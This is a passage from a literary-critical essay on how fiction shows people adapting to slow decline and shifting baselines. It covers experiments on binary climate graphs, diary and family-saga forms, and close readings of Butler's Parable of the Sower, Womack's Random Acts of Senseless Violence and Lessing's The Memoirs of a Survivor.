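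The newspapers' skating reports had become an unintended, dated record of the climate. Residents remembered the old baseline too. Liu told Grist that people had definitely noticed they could get onto the ice less often, but hadn't necessarily connected this with climate change. They lacked a reason to think the change mattered beyond the lake.

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) then tested whether a record of this kind affects people more than a temperature record does. They told participants about an invented town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers generated the two sets of data with matched correlations, so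 that the trend over time was equally strong in both (*Informing the Boiling Frog*).

Everyone then rated how much climate change had affected the town, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.5 among people who had seen the lake graph and 6.6 among those who had seen the temperatures, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With real records from five lakes in the Northern Hemisphere, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. People who had seen only the lake graph also thought the temperature had changed more than those who had seen the temperatures did. The difference persisted when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures to make the warming obvious.

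Across experiments with 799 participants, Liu and colleagues estimated the effect at d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), meaning that the two groups' average ratings differed by 0.4 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual ratings spread. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the lake would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the temperatures about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect is reliable but moderate, and many people who saw the temperatures were more alarmed than many who saw the lake.

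To find out why the lake made more of an impression, the researchers used computational modelling and further experiments with 398 participants. They asked people whether they saw a point where the pattern changed, and which year had the biggest shift. Of those who saw the lake data, 73% reported such a point, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely about when it came. In both groups, people who saw a break rated the impact of climate change higher. But the data contained only a gradual trend, and Liu and colleagues call the break an "illusion" of sudden change.

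A simple calculation shows how the illusion can arise. Suppose the lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below 0°C, and winters vary around their long-term average with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. If the long-term average is −1.5°C, the lake will freeze in about five winters out of six. If that average rises steadily to +1.5°C over eighty years, the lake will then freeze in only about one winter out of six. The rise is less than 0.04°C a year, which is hard to see on a temperature graph because individual winters differ by a degree or two. But a graph of the lake shows ice in most of the early winters and few of the last ones, so people see a boundary somewhere in between.

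The sudden break may be only part of the explanation. *Informing the Boiling Frog* allows that people may also have felt more for the lake, or needed less effort to understand it. Unlike a mean winter temperature, a frozen lake is a place where people do things. The distinction hardly matters to a novelist, because a good fixed marker in a story will usually change suddenly and also be easy to understand or care about.

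### From graphs to stories

Participants in the experiments saw eighty winters at once on a single graph, whereas a reader of a novel meets them one at a time, perhaps fifty pages apart, and has to remember the earlier ones. The results therefore don't establish that a novel with a frozen lake will move readers 0.4 of a standard deviation more than a novel with a thermometer. Yes-or-no markers may have a further advantage in a novel, since it is easier to remember that the children skated in chapter two than that it was minus three, but the experiments didn't test memory.

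The graphs also had no narrator. In a diary novel, the reader learns of the decline from someone who attaches little importance to it, and readers tend to trust a likeable narrator. Her calm could cancel the effect of the marker, or strengthen it if the reader notices that she ought to be more upset. The experiments don't show which is more likely, and literary scholarship doesn't settle it either. Battiloro makes many claims about how these novels affect readers, but bases them on a theoretical model of reading, which Battiloro says permits speculation without empirical data.

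Liu and colleagues' findings support the narrower claim that when a novelist can show the same trend through either a quantity that changes gradually or an event that happens or doesn't, the event will probably make the change easier to see. In *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, Dubey gives other examples from published graphics. One shows whether each year in a city such as Toronto or Berlin had a white Christmas. Another shows the decline of Arctic sea ice in three snapshots, from 1980, 2000 and 2019. Dubey, who worked on the lake experiments, thinks these graphics succeed for the same reason, though that is his interpretation and not a further result. A novelist can do much the same in a diary, by having the diarist write on the same holiday every year or by leaving long gaps between entries so that each is a snapshot.

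A marker that flips from yes to no gives a story of slow decline something it badly needs, an event that readers can experience. But it also creates the illusion of a sudden break, and incremental collapse is supposed to have no decisive moment. If the whole novel relies on one marker, readers may think that things were fine until the lake stopped freezing and terrible afterwards, as in a story about a sudden catastrophe. Jennifer Marlon, who studies climate communication at Yale, similarly told Grist that yes-or-no visuals tend to lose the complexity of the data.

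A writer can help readers notice the change by using several markers that fail at different times. The school closes in one year and the buses stop in another, while the post unexpectedly keeps coming. A marker can also return for a while, as when a lake freezes once after three winters without ice. The diarist will take this as proof that things are back to normal, but a reader who has been keeping count will know that they aren't.

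A yes-or-no marker also suits the diary especially well because nobody can recognise the last occurrence when it happens. A diarist who writes "Skated this afternoon, ice a bit thin by the boathouse" doesn't know that she will never skate there again. Several winters have to pass before it becomes clear that the entry recorded her last skate. By then it is many pages back, and a reader may remember it, but the diarist almost certainly won't. A narrator looking back could hardly mention the same afternoon without saying that it was the last time.

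### The older witness and the later editor

A diarist born after the water began to fail, unlike the one discussed so far, never lived through the better conditions. She lacks the old baseline, so her first entry already treats two hours of water a day as normal. The reader then depends on an older witness to say what has been lost.

In *Human Generations and the Environmental Crisis in Literature, Film, and Other Media*, their introduction to a journal issue, Fuchs and Maierhofer (2023) summarise an article by Teresa Botelho on two Indigenous climate novels, Alexis Wright's *The Swan Book* and Cherie Dimaline's *The Marrow Thieves*. Botelho argues that the old people in these novels are carriers of memory more than adversaries burdened with guilt. Fuchs and Maierhofer note that elsewhere people often blame older generations for ruining the planet. That resentment could be useful in a diary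 novel. A girl who blames her grandmother's generation for the shortage may dismiss her grandmother's stories of hot baths as nostalgia or bragging, and write them down only to make fun of them. The reader then learns the old baseline without the girl having to accept it.

A witness can describe only so much of the past. Fuchs and Maierhofer quote the ocean chemist David Archer, who says he can picture about a century in either direction, partly because he knows people who knew people who were alive at the start of the last century. A grandmother can describe her own childhood and, from what she was told, some of her grandmother's, but readers need documents to see a change that takes longer than that.

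Witnesses can be wrong, through personal amnesia or because they idealise their youth. The reader can't tell whether to trust a grandmother's memories unless the story includes independent evidence, such as a bathtub in which the family now stores potatoes. She can also be too convincing. Once all the other characters believe her, they know what they have lost, and the novel becomes one about grief or revolt.

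In *Cloud Atlas*, a later editor supplies hindsight. Ewing's son Jackson has published the journal and added footnotes. Ewing had visited the Chatham Islands and heard how Maori invaders, with British support, had slaughtered the peaceful Moriori who lived there. In a note on some Moriori tree carvings, Jackson writes that the Moriori are now close to extinction, so he thinks they can no longer be betrayed. From this remark, the reader learns what has become of the Moriori a generation later. It also shows Jackson's own baseline. He treats the end of a people as a settled fact, whose practical consequence is that he may now print his father's secrets.

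An editor therefore gives the reader a later standard, but not a neutral one. Mitchell also has a composer, Robert Frobisher, find half of the published journal in 1931 and suspect that it is too well structured to be genuine. Adding an editor to any diary novel invites the same suspicion, because the editor might have chosen the entries to make a point. A later reader can also fail to correct the diarist. In Amy Sackville's *The Still Point*, which Battiloro also discusses, Julia reads the diary of the Arctic explorer Edward Mackley and is so absorbed that she adopts its heroic view of exploration. She gives up that view only after a revelation about her family.

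A writer can do the editor's job more lightly with a heading. If the diarist complains about her neighbour's dog in an entry headed "The last winter of the reservoir", the reader will understand at once that she is worrying about the wrong thing. But a heading like this shows readers what to look for, and they will probably feel the decline more if they have to find it themselves.

### Diary, memoir and family saga

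The woman who calls two hours of water a good day has got used to the shortage, but she would show personal amnesia only if she said something false about the past. If she writes in the sixth year that the water has only ever come on in the mornings, her own entry from the first year shows that this is false.

That contradiction would disappear in a memoir. If she wrote the whole story from memory in the sixth year, her false belief would also shape her account of the first year, and the reader would have nothing to check it against. If her memory were sound, she would know what she had lost and would presumably say so. A novelist can avoid this problem by having another character object, or by letting the narrator quote an old letter, but this amounts to putting a piece of a diary into the memoir.

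Retrospective narration shows generational amnesia much better than a diary does, because a narrator who remembers can address people who don't. It can also deal openly with responsibility. In the last part of Hanya Yanagihara's *To Paradise*, the scientist Charles Griffith has helped run a harsh official response to a series of pandemics, and that response has gradually turned the United States into a dictatorship. He asks himself, "How far back do I have to go?" He knows that things went wrong but can't find the decision that caused it. He asks this because he has finally seen the whole incremental collapse, and a diarist in the middle of it would not know to ask.

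The third possibility is a novel that follows several generations. Caracciolo (2024), in *Generational Time and Multilinear Form in the Climate Change Novel*, discusses a group of such books using Kathleen Woodward's term "generational time", which means understanding the future through the two, three or four generations whose lives we care about. These multilinear novels set separate storylines side by side, and the further apart the storylines are in time, the more the book needs something to connect them, such as kinship in a family saga. Caracciolo mainly asks whether the form can widen the idea of kinship beyond blood relations and human beings. The form also suits generational amnesia well, because each new set of characters starts from conditions that would have shocked the previous one, and only the reader has seen both sets of conditions.

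Annie Proulx's *Barkskins* follows the descendants of two Frenchmen in North America for more than three hundred years while people cut down the forests. It dates its ten parts and includes two family trees at the end, so a reader can always work out how much time has passed. James Bradley's *Clade*, which covers three generations in a warming world, has no such aids, and the reader has to infer from a child's age or a divorce how many years separate the chapters. This makes each new normal more disorienting, but also makes it hard to judge how fast things are getting worse.

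*To Paradise* uses the same markers across two centuries. A house on Washington Square in New York belongs to a wealthy family in the first part and has been divided into flats by the last. In Yanagihara's invented nineteenth century, New York law allows men to marry each other and people think nothing of it, but by the end of the twenty-first the state has taken that right away. The same surnames recur throughout, but the reader can never establish how the people who share them are related. In this family saga the past is no longer handed down, and the characters could not recover the old baseline even if they wanted to.

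Somebody may still have to point out the pattern. Namwali Serpell's *The Old Drift* follows three families in Zambia over more than a century. Between chapters, a swarm of mosquitoes comments on the action, rather like a Greek chorus, and tells the reader that humanity's great mistake was "forgetting the weather". The swarm has an advantage over a human editor because it doesn't belong to any generation, but a narrator who announces what everyone has forgotten runs the same risk as an explanatory heading.

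Sagas show personal amnesia less well. When a character has only a chapter or two, the reader rarely sees that person's standards change and has to assume that the decades have had an effect. What looks like forgetting may also be deliberate avoidance. In *Clade*, a couple absorbed in their young son shut out the news of blizzards and tornadoes because, for the moment, the three of them are safe. They know that the world is changing, so neither kind of amnesia applies to them.

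A diary has the opposite limits, since it seldom outlasts one life. To show both kinds of forgetting, a novelist could let the woman's daughter take over the diary. In her last entries, the mother would misremember the years when the water ran all day. The daughter, who never knew those years, would start with two hours of water as her baseline and first call a day "bad" when no water came.

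## Parable of the Sower read against the idea

Lauren Olamina begins the diary that makes up *Parable of the Sower* on her fifteenth birthday, 20 July 2024. She lives in Robledo, an invented suburb twenty miles from Los Angeles, where a few families have walled themselves in. Her father is a Baptist minister and college dean, and her stepmother, Cory, teaches the neighbourhood's children because parents no longer dare to send them out to school. In July 2027, attackers burn the neighbourhood down and kill most of its residents. Lauren walks north with two other survivors, gathers companions on the road and starts a small farming community in northern California. The diary ends on 10 October 2027, according to EBSCO's *Parable of the Sower*.

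In *Confronting Environmental and Social Crises*, Vargas (2009) quotes an interview with *Essence* magazine in which Butler described her method as looking at the problems people were neglecting and giving them about thirty years to become "full-fledged disasters". In *Devil Girl From Mars*, a talk at MIT, Butler (1998) called the novel an "if-this-goes-on" story, a category she took from the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and said she hoped it wasn't prophecy. Her United States has grown "very weary and collapsed", much as the Soviet Union did, rather than being defeated by an enemy.

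For the first readers, the thirty years of neglect began in the year they were living in. Lauren can't record the old baseline in her first entry, as the woman with the failing water supply did, because most of the loss has already happened and she is too young to have seen what came before. Butler could rely on her readers to supply that baseline, since in 1993 they had street lights and cheap water.

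### Stars, walls and a baptism

In her first entry Lauren describes a dream, the second half of which is a memory from when she was seven, in 2016 or 2017. She and Cory are taking in the washing after dark, and Cory says she couldn't see so many stars when she was little. Lauren is puzzled, since everyone can see them, and Cory explains that city lights used to hide them. When Lauren objects that there are city lights now, Cory tells her that children have no idea how brightly cities used to shine, "and not that long ago". Lauren says she would rather have the stars, and Cory replies that she would rather have the lights, "but we can afford the stars".

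This is generational amnesia, with an older witness there to correct it. Lauren's baseline is a dark city, and Cory's is the bright one she grew up in. But Cory's baseline was already lowered. Her mother used to tell her that the few stars they could see were windows into heaven, and seems not to have found it odd that there were so few, though someone who remembered the sky before electric light would have. Lauren has regained a view that earlier generations lost, and she has it because her neighbours are too poor for lamps, so knowing how far the baseline has moved wouldn't tell her whether to be glad.

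The wall is a simpler case. "Crazy to live without a wall to protect you," Lauren writes the next day. There was no wall in 2010, when robbers murdered her grandparents and her father inherited their house. By the night of the stars, six or seven years later, the wall looms nearby like a crouching animal. Her father remembers Robledo as rich, green and unwalled, and so dull that as a young man he couldn't wait to leave. His boredom makes the memory easier to believe, just as the fisherman's annoyance at finding tuna in his mackerel nets made his account easier to believe.

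On 21 July a group of children and armed adults cycles across town so that Lauren and six others can be baptized in a real church. Somebody had burned down her father's own church with gasoline, killing seven homeless people asleep inside. On the way the group passes at least three corpses, one of them headless. Lauren catches herself looking around for the head, and after that she tries not to look at all. In her account, nobody says anything about the bodies. For the adults, she writes, the outing is like stepping back into "the good old days", and they never miss a chance to tell the children how great life will be once the country recovers. Most of the children are just pleased to get outside the wall.

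At the church, Lauren counts five or six dozen people. They would look like a big crowd in her family's front rooms, but here they are a tiny scattering, because the building dates from a time when more people came. Lauren can make the comparison because she has seen both rooms, but a child who had only been to services at home would think the turnout was excellent.

### What goes without saying

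In the entry for 30 July 2024, Lauren's father says that water now costs several times as much as gasoline. Butler doesn't need to give a price in dollars, since general inflation would have raised both prices. The comparison was startling to a reader in 1993, but it will soon stop startling people in Robledo. Hardly anyone there except arsonists and the rich still buys gasoline, and a child a few years younger than Lauren may not know what it should cost.

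Scarcity has also changed people's manners. "You're supposed to be dirty now," Lauren explains. Anyone clean looks like a show-off and risks a beating. Cory keeps to the standard of her youth and still makes Lauren's brothers wash, so they throw dirt on themselves as soon as they get away from the house. They know her standard but don't want to be beaten. Fishermen aren't attacked for remembering larger catches, but people in a town can force a new baseline on someone who remembers the old one.

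That same evening the last big "Window Wall" television in the neighbourhood stops working. The Yannis family bought it around the time Lauren was born, when they had money, and lately they have been charging the neighbours to watch. Lauren notes that the screen has gone dark "for good", though most diarists can't recognise the last time a thing happens. She is less struck by the killing of Mr Yannis, a dentist who was shot on his way home two years earlier. The police investigated, collected their fee and found nothing. She writes that people get killed like that all the time.

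Lauren has accepted more than she realises. In her entry for 1 February 2025, three-year-old Amy Dunn sets fire to her family's garage, and the neighbours put it out with hoses, shovels and wet blankets. "Of course, no one called the fire department," Lauren writes. She explains that nobody would take on the fees to save an empty garage, and that the water will be hard enough to pay for, but it doesn't occur to her to explain why a fire department would charge at all.

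Amy dies that March. According to LitCharts' study guide *Parable of the Sower*, rain falls for the first time in six years, people put out buckets, and Lauren runs outside and gets happily soaked. The next day she learns that somebody outside the wall has fired through the metal gate and killed Amy, probably without aiming at anyone. Robledo's residents hear gunfire so often that nobody would have noticed the shot, whereas in 1993 a shot on a quiet suburban street would have brought people to their windows. But years of hearing gunfire have not prepared Amy's family for her death. Her mother, who never liked her, can't stop crying, and the family gives the police money it doesn't have.

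### Joanne and the president

After Amy's death, Lauren tries to persuade her friend Joanne Garfield that the neighbourhood won't last. She cites news of cholera in the South, measles in the East, tornadoes, a blizzard, and a drug that makes people want to light fires. She says people will one day blast the gate open. Joanne accepts most of the facts but not the conclusion. In the passage LitCharts quotes, she says, "You can't read the future," and Lauren replies that you can, and that it's easy once you get past the fear.

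Joanne knows that things are getting worse, so her baseline has not shifted, but she is fifteen, can't afford college and has nowhere to go. She resembles the friends Butler described at MIT, who had stopped following the news because it depressed them and they felt they could do nothing about it. Joanne then tells her parents an exaggerated version of the conversation, and Lauren's father orders Lauren to stop panicking people, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Parable of the Sower*. By the spring of 2025, the neighbours practise shooting together but consider it rude to say what the practice is for.

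Joanne's mother is counting on the new president, Christopher Donner, to bring back "normal", but Joanne and Lauren doubt it. Lauren sees him as a symbol of the past for people to hold on to. During the campaign, her father was the only person she knew who planned to vote, and he planned to vote for Donner. Politicians have promised a return to the twentieth century for as long as she can remember, so longing for a lost normal is part of the world she grew up in.

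The voters' baseline is the America of their youth, and it hasn't moved. Donner promises to take the country back to that time, but the voters don't see that it includes the years around 1993, when, by Butler's account, people were neglecting the problems that have since ruined them. In 1993, Los Angeles had just come through the 1992 riots and a six-year drought.

### Thieves, a company town and one night in July

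Thieves start by robbing the vegetable gardens, and the neighbours set up an armed watch. Later the thieves break into the houses. "No garden theft this time," Lauren writes in 2026, after three men have broken into the Cruz family's home and killed a seventy-five-year-old woman. LitCharts notes that this is the seventh "incident" since the death of her brother Keith. The word makes the robberies sound routine, but Lauren is still counting them. She compares each one with a time, only a couple of years earlier, when the wall mostly kept people out, and she writes that the community is falling apart.

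Meanwhile a corporation has taken over a town called Olivar and is offering jobs and protection to people who will work for very little. In *Genre and Environmentalism*, Mayer compares Olivar to the company towns of the early twentieth century, whose inhabitants gave up their freedom in exchange for safety. Families compete to get in, and Joanne's succeeds. Lauren thinks of her grandmother's old science fiction novels, in which the hero always outwitted or escaped the company. She has never read one in which he fought "to get taken in and underpaid".

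Lauren never lived in a country where Olivar would have seemed outrageous, so her baseline for judging it comes from books. Other people can lose their baseline when the vocabulary changes. Butler said at MIT that slavery is legal in the novel "because it isn't called 'slavery'", so a person looking for it by that name would not find it.

In July 2027 a mob breaks through the wall and in one night destroys everything Lauren has been recording. She writes that her writing is the only familiar thing she has left. The rest of the book follows her on the road.

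There she meets Bankole, a doctor of her father's generation who becomes her lover. He remarks that governments still exist, "in name at least", and that money is still good. "That amazes me," he says. He remembers the old country well, but he compares the present with the complete breakdown he has come to expect, so a working dollar is a pleasant surprise. Lauren has used money all her life and would hardly think to mention that it works.

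Biblioklept's *A review of Octavia Butler's dystopian novel Parable of the Sower* (2019) quotes Bankole's remark while complaining that Butler never makes clear how bad things have got. Feral dogs hunt people, yet elections are peaceful and the characters can shop in a superstore. The reviewer then suggests a better explanation, that Lauren doesn't know what the country was like before her and so can't say how far it has fallen. The superstore also seems right for a slow collapse, because if institutions fail one at a time, some will still be standing in odd places.

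### Noticing, forgetting and remembering too well

A student reviewer in 34th Street (2025) considers the "frightening ease with which we settle into new normals" the novel's most relevant lesson. The diary amply supports this reading. Much of it consists of chores and shopping lists, and the fire bill, the dirty clothes and the unremarked gunshot are strong examples of a shifted baseline.

The same reviewer also finds Lauren tiresome because she keeps making predictions, complaining that nobody else can see what is coming, and turning out to be right. Her foresight is a problem for the idea too, because the narrator of a novel about people who fail to notice a decline notices almost everything. Butler even gives her "hyperempathy", a delusion caused by her mother's drug use before she was born, which makes her feel any pain she sees. This makes the decline hard for her to ignore. She can't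 get used to the sight of wounds, as other people in Robledo can, so she can only look away, as she does on the ride to the baptism.

Lauren lacks the old baseline. Near the end, Bankole says he wishes she could have known the country "when it was still salvageable". She answers that it might survive, changed but still itself, and he replies, "I don't think you can understand what we've lost." He is probably right. Lauren sees clearly how fast things are getting worse but has little idea how far they have already fallen. These are separate quantities in the felt-change arithmetic, and a person needs to know only the speed to see what is coming. Lauren's own few years of memory are enough for her to write, at fifteen, that the adults keep promising improvement and that it has never come.

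The adults have the opposite problem. Vargas points out that Lauren's parents remember the prosperity of the 1990s and don't question the wish to go back to it. "People have changed the climate of the world," Lauren says. "Now they're waiting for the old days to come back." But according to Mayer, her father insists that only God could change the world in such an important way. Mayer thinks this view encourages the false hope that holding on will be enough. Craps's short essay, also titled *Parable of the Sower*, likewise treats nostalgia as the mistake that Lauren recognizes.

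Unlike Pauly's fisheries managers, who forgot the old stock and set their target too low, the adults of Robledo remember the old country and have a very high target, but they treat it as a forecast. If normal life is coming back, every new loss is temporary and needs no plan. They have adapted in practice, with their rifles and acorn bread, without conceding that this is now how they live. Because nobody acts, this looks like shifting baseline syndrome from outside, but their thinking is nearly the reverse, and reminding them of the past would make it worse.

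In *Parable of the Talents*, the sequel Butler published in 1998, a Christian nationalist reminds Americans of a better past and wins the presidency by promising to restore the country's greatness. His slogan, as Jackson (2026) notes, is "Make America Great Again". Ronald Reagan had used nearly the same words in 1980, so here too Butler was drawing on what she saw around her. The president's supporters seize Lauren's new community and turn it into a prison camp.

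All this counts against the popular view that societies fail to act because they forget. In Robledo, the people who best remember better times do the least, while Lauren, who has no memory of those times, packs an emergency bag. A novel can't show that real people behave this way, but this one does show that Butler, a very careful observer of Los Angeles, found it believable. A story about forgetting would have needed adults who no longer remembered how things used to be.

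The fire destroys the neighbourhood in one night, which isn't incremental collapse, and a reader could take the first half of the book as the build-up to an ordinary catastrophe. Craps thinks that Butler avoids sudden endings, and quotes Lauren's phrase about things "disintegrating bit by bit". Both descriptions are fair, because such a fire is the end of the world for the people who live there and another news item for anyone watching elsewhere. On the evening the Window Wall fails, the last pictures it shows include whole blocks of Los Angeles burning. The families of Robledo watch, and then worry about what Mrs Yannis will do for money. Three years later, their own block burns.

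### How Lauren tells adaptation from surrender

Lauren founds a religion, Earthseed, on the statement that "God is Change". Its followers are meant to shape change as well as accept it. The statement alone could be read as a creed for people whose baselines have shifted, because if change is the only lasting truth, no earlier state of the world has any special claim. One verse does end with people yielding to God, but they first shape God "with forethought and work". In another, at the head of the chapter about the garage fire, God's victims can become partners by learning to adapt or shapers by planning, but they remain "God's prey" if they are shortsighted and afraid.

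So she judges any adjustment by whether the person making it is looking ahead. Wearing filthy clothes outside the wall only gets a child home safely today. The emergency packs that Lauren urges on Joanne make sense only to someone who has admitted that the wall will fall. The adults believe they are the ones refusing to give in because they won't lower their standards, but by this test they have surrendered, since they do nothing to meet those standards.

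The test is incomplete, though, because forethought helps people prepare for changes but doesn't help them decide which ones to refuse. The Garfields also looked ahead when they applied to Olivar, and they could have used Lauren's verses about adapting to justify the move. Lauren rejects Olivar because she thinks people shouldn't give up their freedom for safety, a belief she got from her reading, including about American slavery. Someone who believed only that God is Change would have no reason to object, so Earthseed needs a fixed standard, which Lauren brings from outside it.

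Vargas makes a related criticism, that Earthseed doesn't recognise the Earth as humanity's home. Its long-term goal, the "Destiny", is to settle other planets, and Craps agrees that this can undermine the effort to improve life on this one. This is arguably the largest lowering of a baseline in the book, since Lauren is prepared to give up a whole planet, though she says so openly. Bankole's doubt applies here too, because Lauren never saw most of what she is giving up.

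### Naming the Pox

Nobody in Lauren's first diary, *Parable of the Sower*, could have named or dated the period they were living through. The name comes in *Parable of the Talents*, where Bankole reports in a memoir near the start that journalists have begun to call the years from 2015 to 2030 the Apocalypse or, more bitterly, the Pox. Reviewers sometimes credit this passage to *Sower*, but Grist correctly says that people call the period this later. The distinction matters because Lauren would have written a different diary if she had known in July 2024 that she was nine years into a fifteen-year catastrophe.

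Bankole also disputes the dates. He thinks the Pox began well before 2015, perhaps before the turn of the millennium, and that it isn't over. He blames it on a refusal to deal with obvious problems. Pauly had to start his catch records in 1950 and admitted that any such date was arbitrary, but Bankole's choice of date matters more. The adults of Robledo are right to remember a healthy country if the Pox started in 2015, but if it started in the 1990s, the good old days were its early stage, and the book's first readers were living through that stage too. By calling the problems obvious, Bankole denies everybody the excuse of having failed to see them.

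*Migrants and Disaster Subcultures in the Late Anthropocene* (Federmayer, 2017) describes *Talents* as assembled by Lauren's daughter from her parents' and uncle's papers. The daughter lost her mother as a baby, grew up with a Christian American family, and regards Lauren's devotion to humanity as a kind of vanity. She has hindsight that Lauren lacked when writing her diary, but she also holds a grudge against her mother.

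Even the first novel contains some hindsight. Each chapter opens with Earthseed verses, apparently from an edition published later. Clausen points out in *Cli-Fi Georgic and Grassroots Mutual Aid* that this framing implies an unseen compiler and shows the reader from the first page that the religion will survive. A reader who notices this will worry less about Lauren than she does about herself.

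### Work, and students who thought it wasn't that bad

The critic Stephanie LeMenager has suggested that climate fiction begins with Butler's *Parable* novels. Clausen reports that LeMenager values them for the "everyday Anthropocene", the day-to-day experience of living in an age when human activity alters the whole planet. For example, Lauren hears about epidemics and storms on the radio, then lists them to Joanne over lunch in her bedroom. LeMenager's phrase describes the diary better than "shifting baseline" does, because it covers the emotional strain on somebody who hasn't got used to the changes and still has to get on with daily life.

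Clausen is more interested in what Lauren does, and reads the novel as a georgic, an old genre about working the land that also teaches readers how to do it. Lauren studies books on native plants, medicine and log cabins, and learns to shoot. On the road she gains companions mostly by offering help to people who need it, and at the end they sit around a campfire and decide one by one whether to stay and farm. Clausen concedes that readers won't learn to make acorn bread from the book, but says they can learn from it that acquiring the skill is worth the trouble.

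His history of the region adds an earlier baseline that none of the characters has. Pasadena, where Butler grew up, and other towns around Los Angeles began as colonies of small farms, whose founders thought families could escape the worst of capitalism by growing their own food. Those founders would have been pleased by Robledo's vegetable plots, but Cory and her husband, two academics who depend on their garden for food, see the same plots as a sign of how much they have lost.

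Clausen taught the novel to undergraduates in 2020, during the pandemic. To his surprise, some of them argued that Butler had got the decade all wrong, since things clearly weren't that bad. His account doesn't support the idea that their baseline had shifted. They were right that the United States of 2020 didn't look like Robledo, and the diary doesn't begin until 2024 anyway. A shifted baseline would show in how they compared 2020 with 2010 or 1993, which Clausen doesn't report. They seem to have compared the present with the novel. A reader who judges a society's troubles against headless corpses can find almost any real year reassuring, and a writer who wants to warn people about slow decline should probably worry about that.

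Other students read the book as a Western about a lone gunslinger, which suggests that they missed the mutual aid in it. Some discussed what to put in their own emergency bags and traced Lauren's route along the freeways. Clausen takes this as a sign that readers naturally look for things they can copy. He doesn't say whether any of them did more than pack a bag.

### Reading the diary in its own years

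The novel reached the *New York Times* bestseller list in September 2020, twenty-seven years after publication, according to Literary Hub's *On the Simple Prophecy of Octavia Butler’s Parable of the Sower*. Haines (2024), introducing a podcast episode about the book, described the shock of rereading it and finding that the first entry was dated that same year. Haines also remarked that some people's future is "other people's present". Butler would have agreed, because she took much of the book from things that were already happening to people most of her readers didn't know.

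Readers can now check the novel's dates, which once placed the story in the future, against real events. In Alta's *The Parable Is Now*, a writer keeps a journal and a log of the news in early 2024 and sets passages from the novel beside them. The log for 11 February records a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown setting fire to a driverless taxi, and the next day's page quotes Butler's lines about the drug that makes people want to start fires. The match is less striking than it first seems, because there are so many news stories in a week. Ten days later the journal records more rain, in one of the wettest Februaries on record, whereas in the novel Robledo had by then gone about five years without any.

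Readers will think Butler a prophet if they count only the novel's matches with later events, or side with Clausen's students if they count only the misses. Either way, they are using the novel as the standard for judging the present, which they couldn't do in 1993. Jackson, writing in 2026, finds its picture of corporate power and weakened labour protections "urgent rather than abstract". That seems a fairer use of the book, since it concerns the direction of change, which was all Butler set out to get right.

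The early readers' baseline is also disappearing. By 2019 the Biblioklept reviewer found it hard to feel the story's original strangeness, because films, games and television had since used so much of it. A reader of Lauren's age has no memory of 1993 to compare with her diary. In the American Housing Survey figures that appear alongside Craps's essay, the number of households in gated communities rose from around 7 million in 2001 to almost 11 million in 2009, the year of Lauren's birth. A reader who grew up in a gated community may take longer than the first readers did to see anything odd about Lauren's wall.

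## Other fictions in which people adapt to loss

Lauren Olamina notices too much to represent people who get used to a decline. Several other writers have chosen a protagonist who does get used to it, and each needed a way to show readers what that character had stopped noticing.

### A diary whose language changes

Jack Womack's 1993 novel *Random Acts of Senseless Violence* (American edition, Grove Atlantic) opens on 15 February in a near-future New York. Lola Hart has just turned twelve and got a diary for her birthday. She lives near Park Avenue, attends a private girls' school and writes the ordinary English of a clever child. She names the diary Anne, which Zissman (2024), in *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (11)*, takes as a nod to Anne Frank and a hint that things won't end well.

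On 23 February, Lola and two friends smell burning in Central Park. Somebody has set a homeless man on fire, and the girls run to look, but he is already in the ambulance. They go back to a friend's flat, talk about periods and listen to music. The television news that night doesn't mention the man. "I remember there used to be when they set people on fire," Lola writes. Since she is only twelve, the news programmes must have stopped reporting such attacks within the last few years. She remembers the earlier standard clearly but doesn't dwell on the change, and goes on to explain why she won't tell her sister, who hates to miss things.

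Lola comments even less on other details. In January the temperature reached eighty degrees Fahrenheit (27°C) for a week, roughly forty degrees above New York's usual January high, and the gym teacher put up the volleyball net. She remembers that week as a great time. Los Angeles and Chicago, where her parents come from, are burning, and she is glad because she found both places horrible.

Lola writes her last entry on 10 July, in what has become a different dialect: "Night's darkened full now and I spec I'm finally set to ride." By then, her parents have run out of work and money, the family has moved to a flat near Harlem, and her father has died. Lola has joined a girls' gang and killed a man with a baseball bat. Mednis (2020), in *The habitat of crime*, lists some of the words she has picked up. Stealing money is "banking", picking pockets is "boosting", attacking someone is "yoking"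 and killing is "exing". Mednis thinks the new names make the acts seem less atrocious. Lola never mentions that her writing has changed, and perhaps she doesn't know.

A diary like the one about the failing water supply depends on the reader remembering a figure from an earlier entry. In Womack's, a reader can compare any two pages a month apart and see the difference in the grammar. The novelist Jo Walton describes a further effect in Reactor's *Random Acts of Senseless Violence* (2008): the dialect arrives so gradually that by the end readers follow it with ease. Their own sense of normal English has shifted with Lola's. That would be a fault in most diary novels, but here readers can notice the shift by turning back to February.

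Mednis also treats Lola's language as a measure of her moral decline, which is harder to accept. Lola learns the dialect from Iz and Jude, two black girls who have spoken it all along, and their rules about violence are stricter than hers. In an online review of *Random Acts of Senseless Violence*, thrak (2013) points out that the two girls never hurt anyone without a reason, and that they turn away from Lola after she murders her father's old boss. The dialect shows whose company Lola keeps, but the reader has to judge her conscience by her actions.

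Lola's move to a new neighbourhood makes the story a less clear example of a shifting baseline. A child who changes schools may pick up new slang in a few months even if society is not collapsing, and Mednis attributes Lola's violence to the place she has moved to. But the city is getting worse too. Lola mentions in passing which parks people can no longer enter, and the army keeps building walls between districts.

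### Looking back on "it"

The narrator of Lessing's *The Memoirs of a Survivor* (1974) has lived through the collapse of an unnamed city and begins, "We all remember that time." She can't show personal amnesia, since she knows what she has lost, but she can say exactly how she and her neighbours used to think.

Her account of the gangs is the best example. They come first to the southern suburbs, where people learn to lock their doors until the danger passes. People in the north, where the narrator lives, consider themselves immune. When gangs do appear there, the first two or three visits seem like isolated incidents. Slowly the residents realise that peace, rather than looting, will be the exception. The number of raids has been rising throughout, but in this passage people's sense of what needs explaining also changes. If gangs come nine weeks in ten, people wonder why the tenth was quiet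 instead of asking what went wrong in the other nine.

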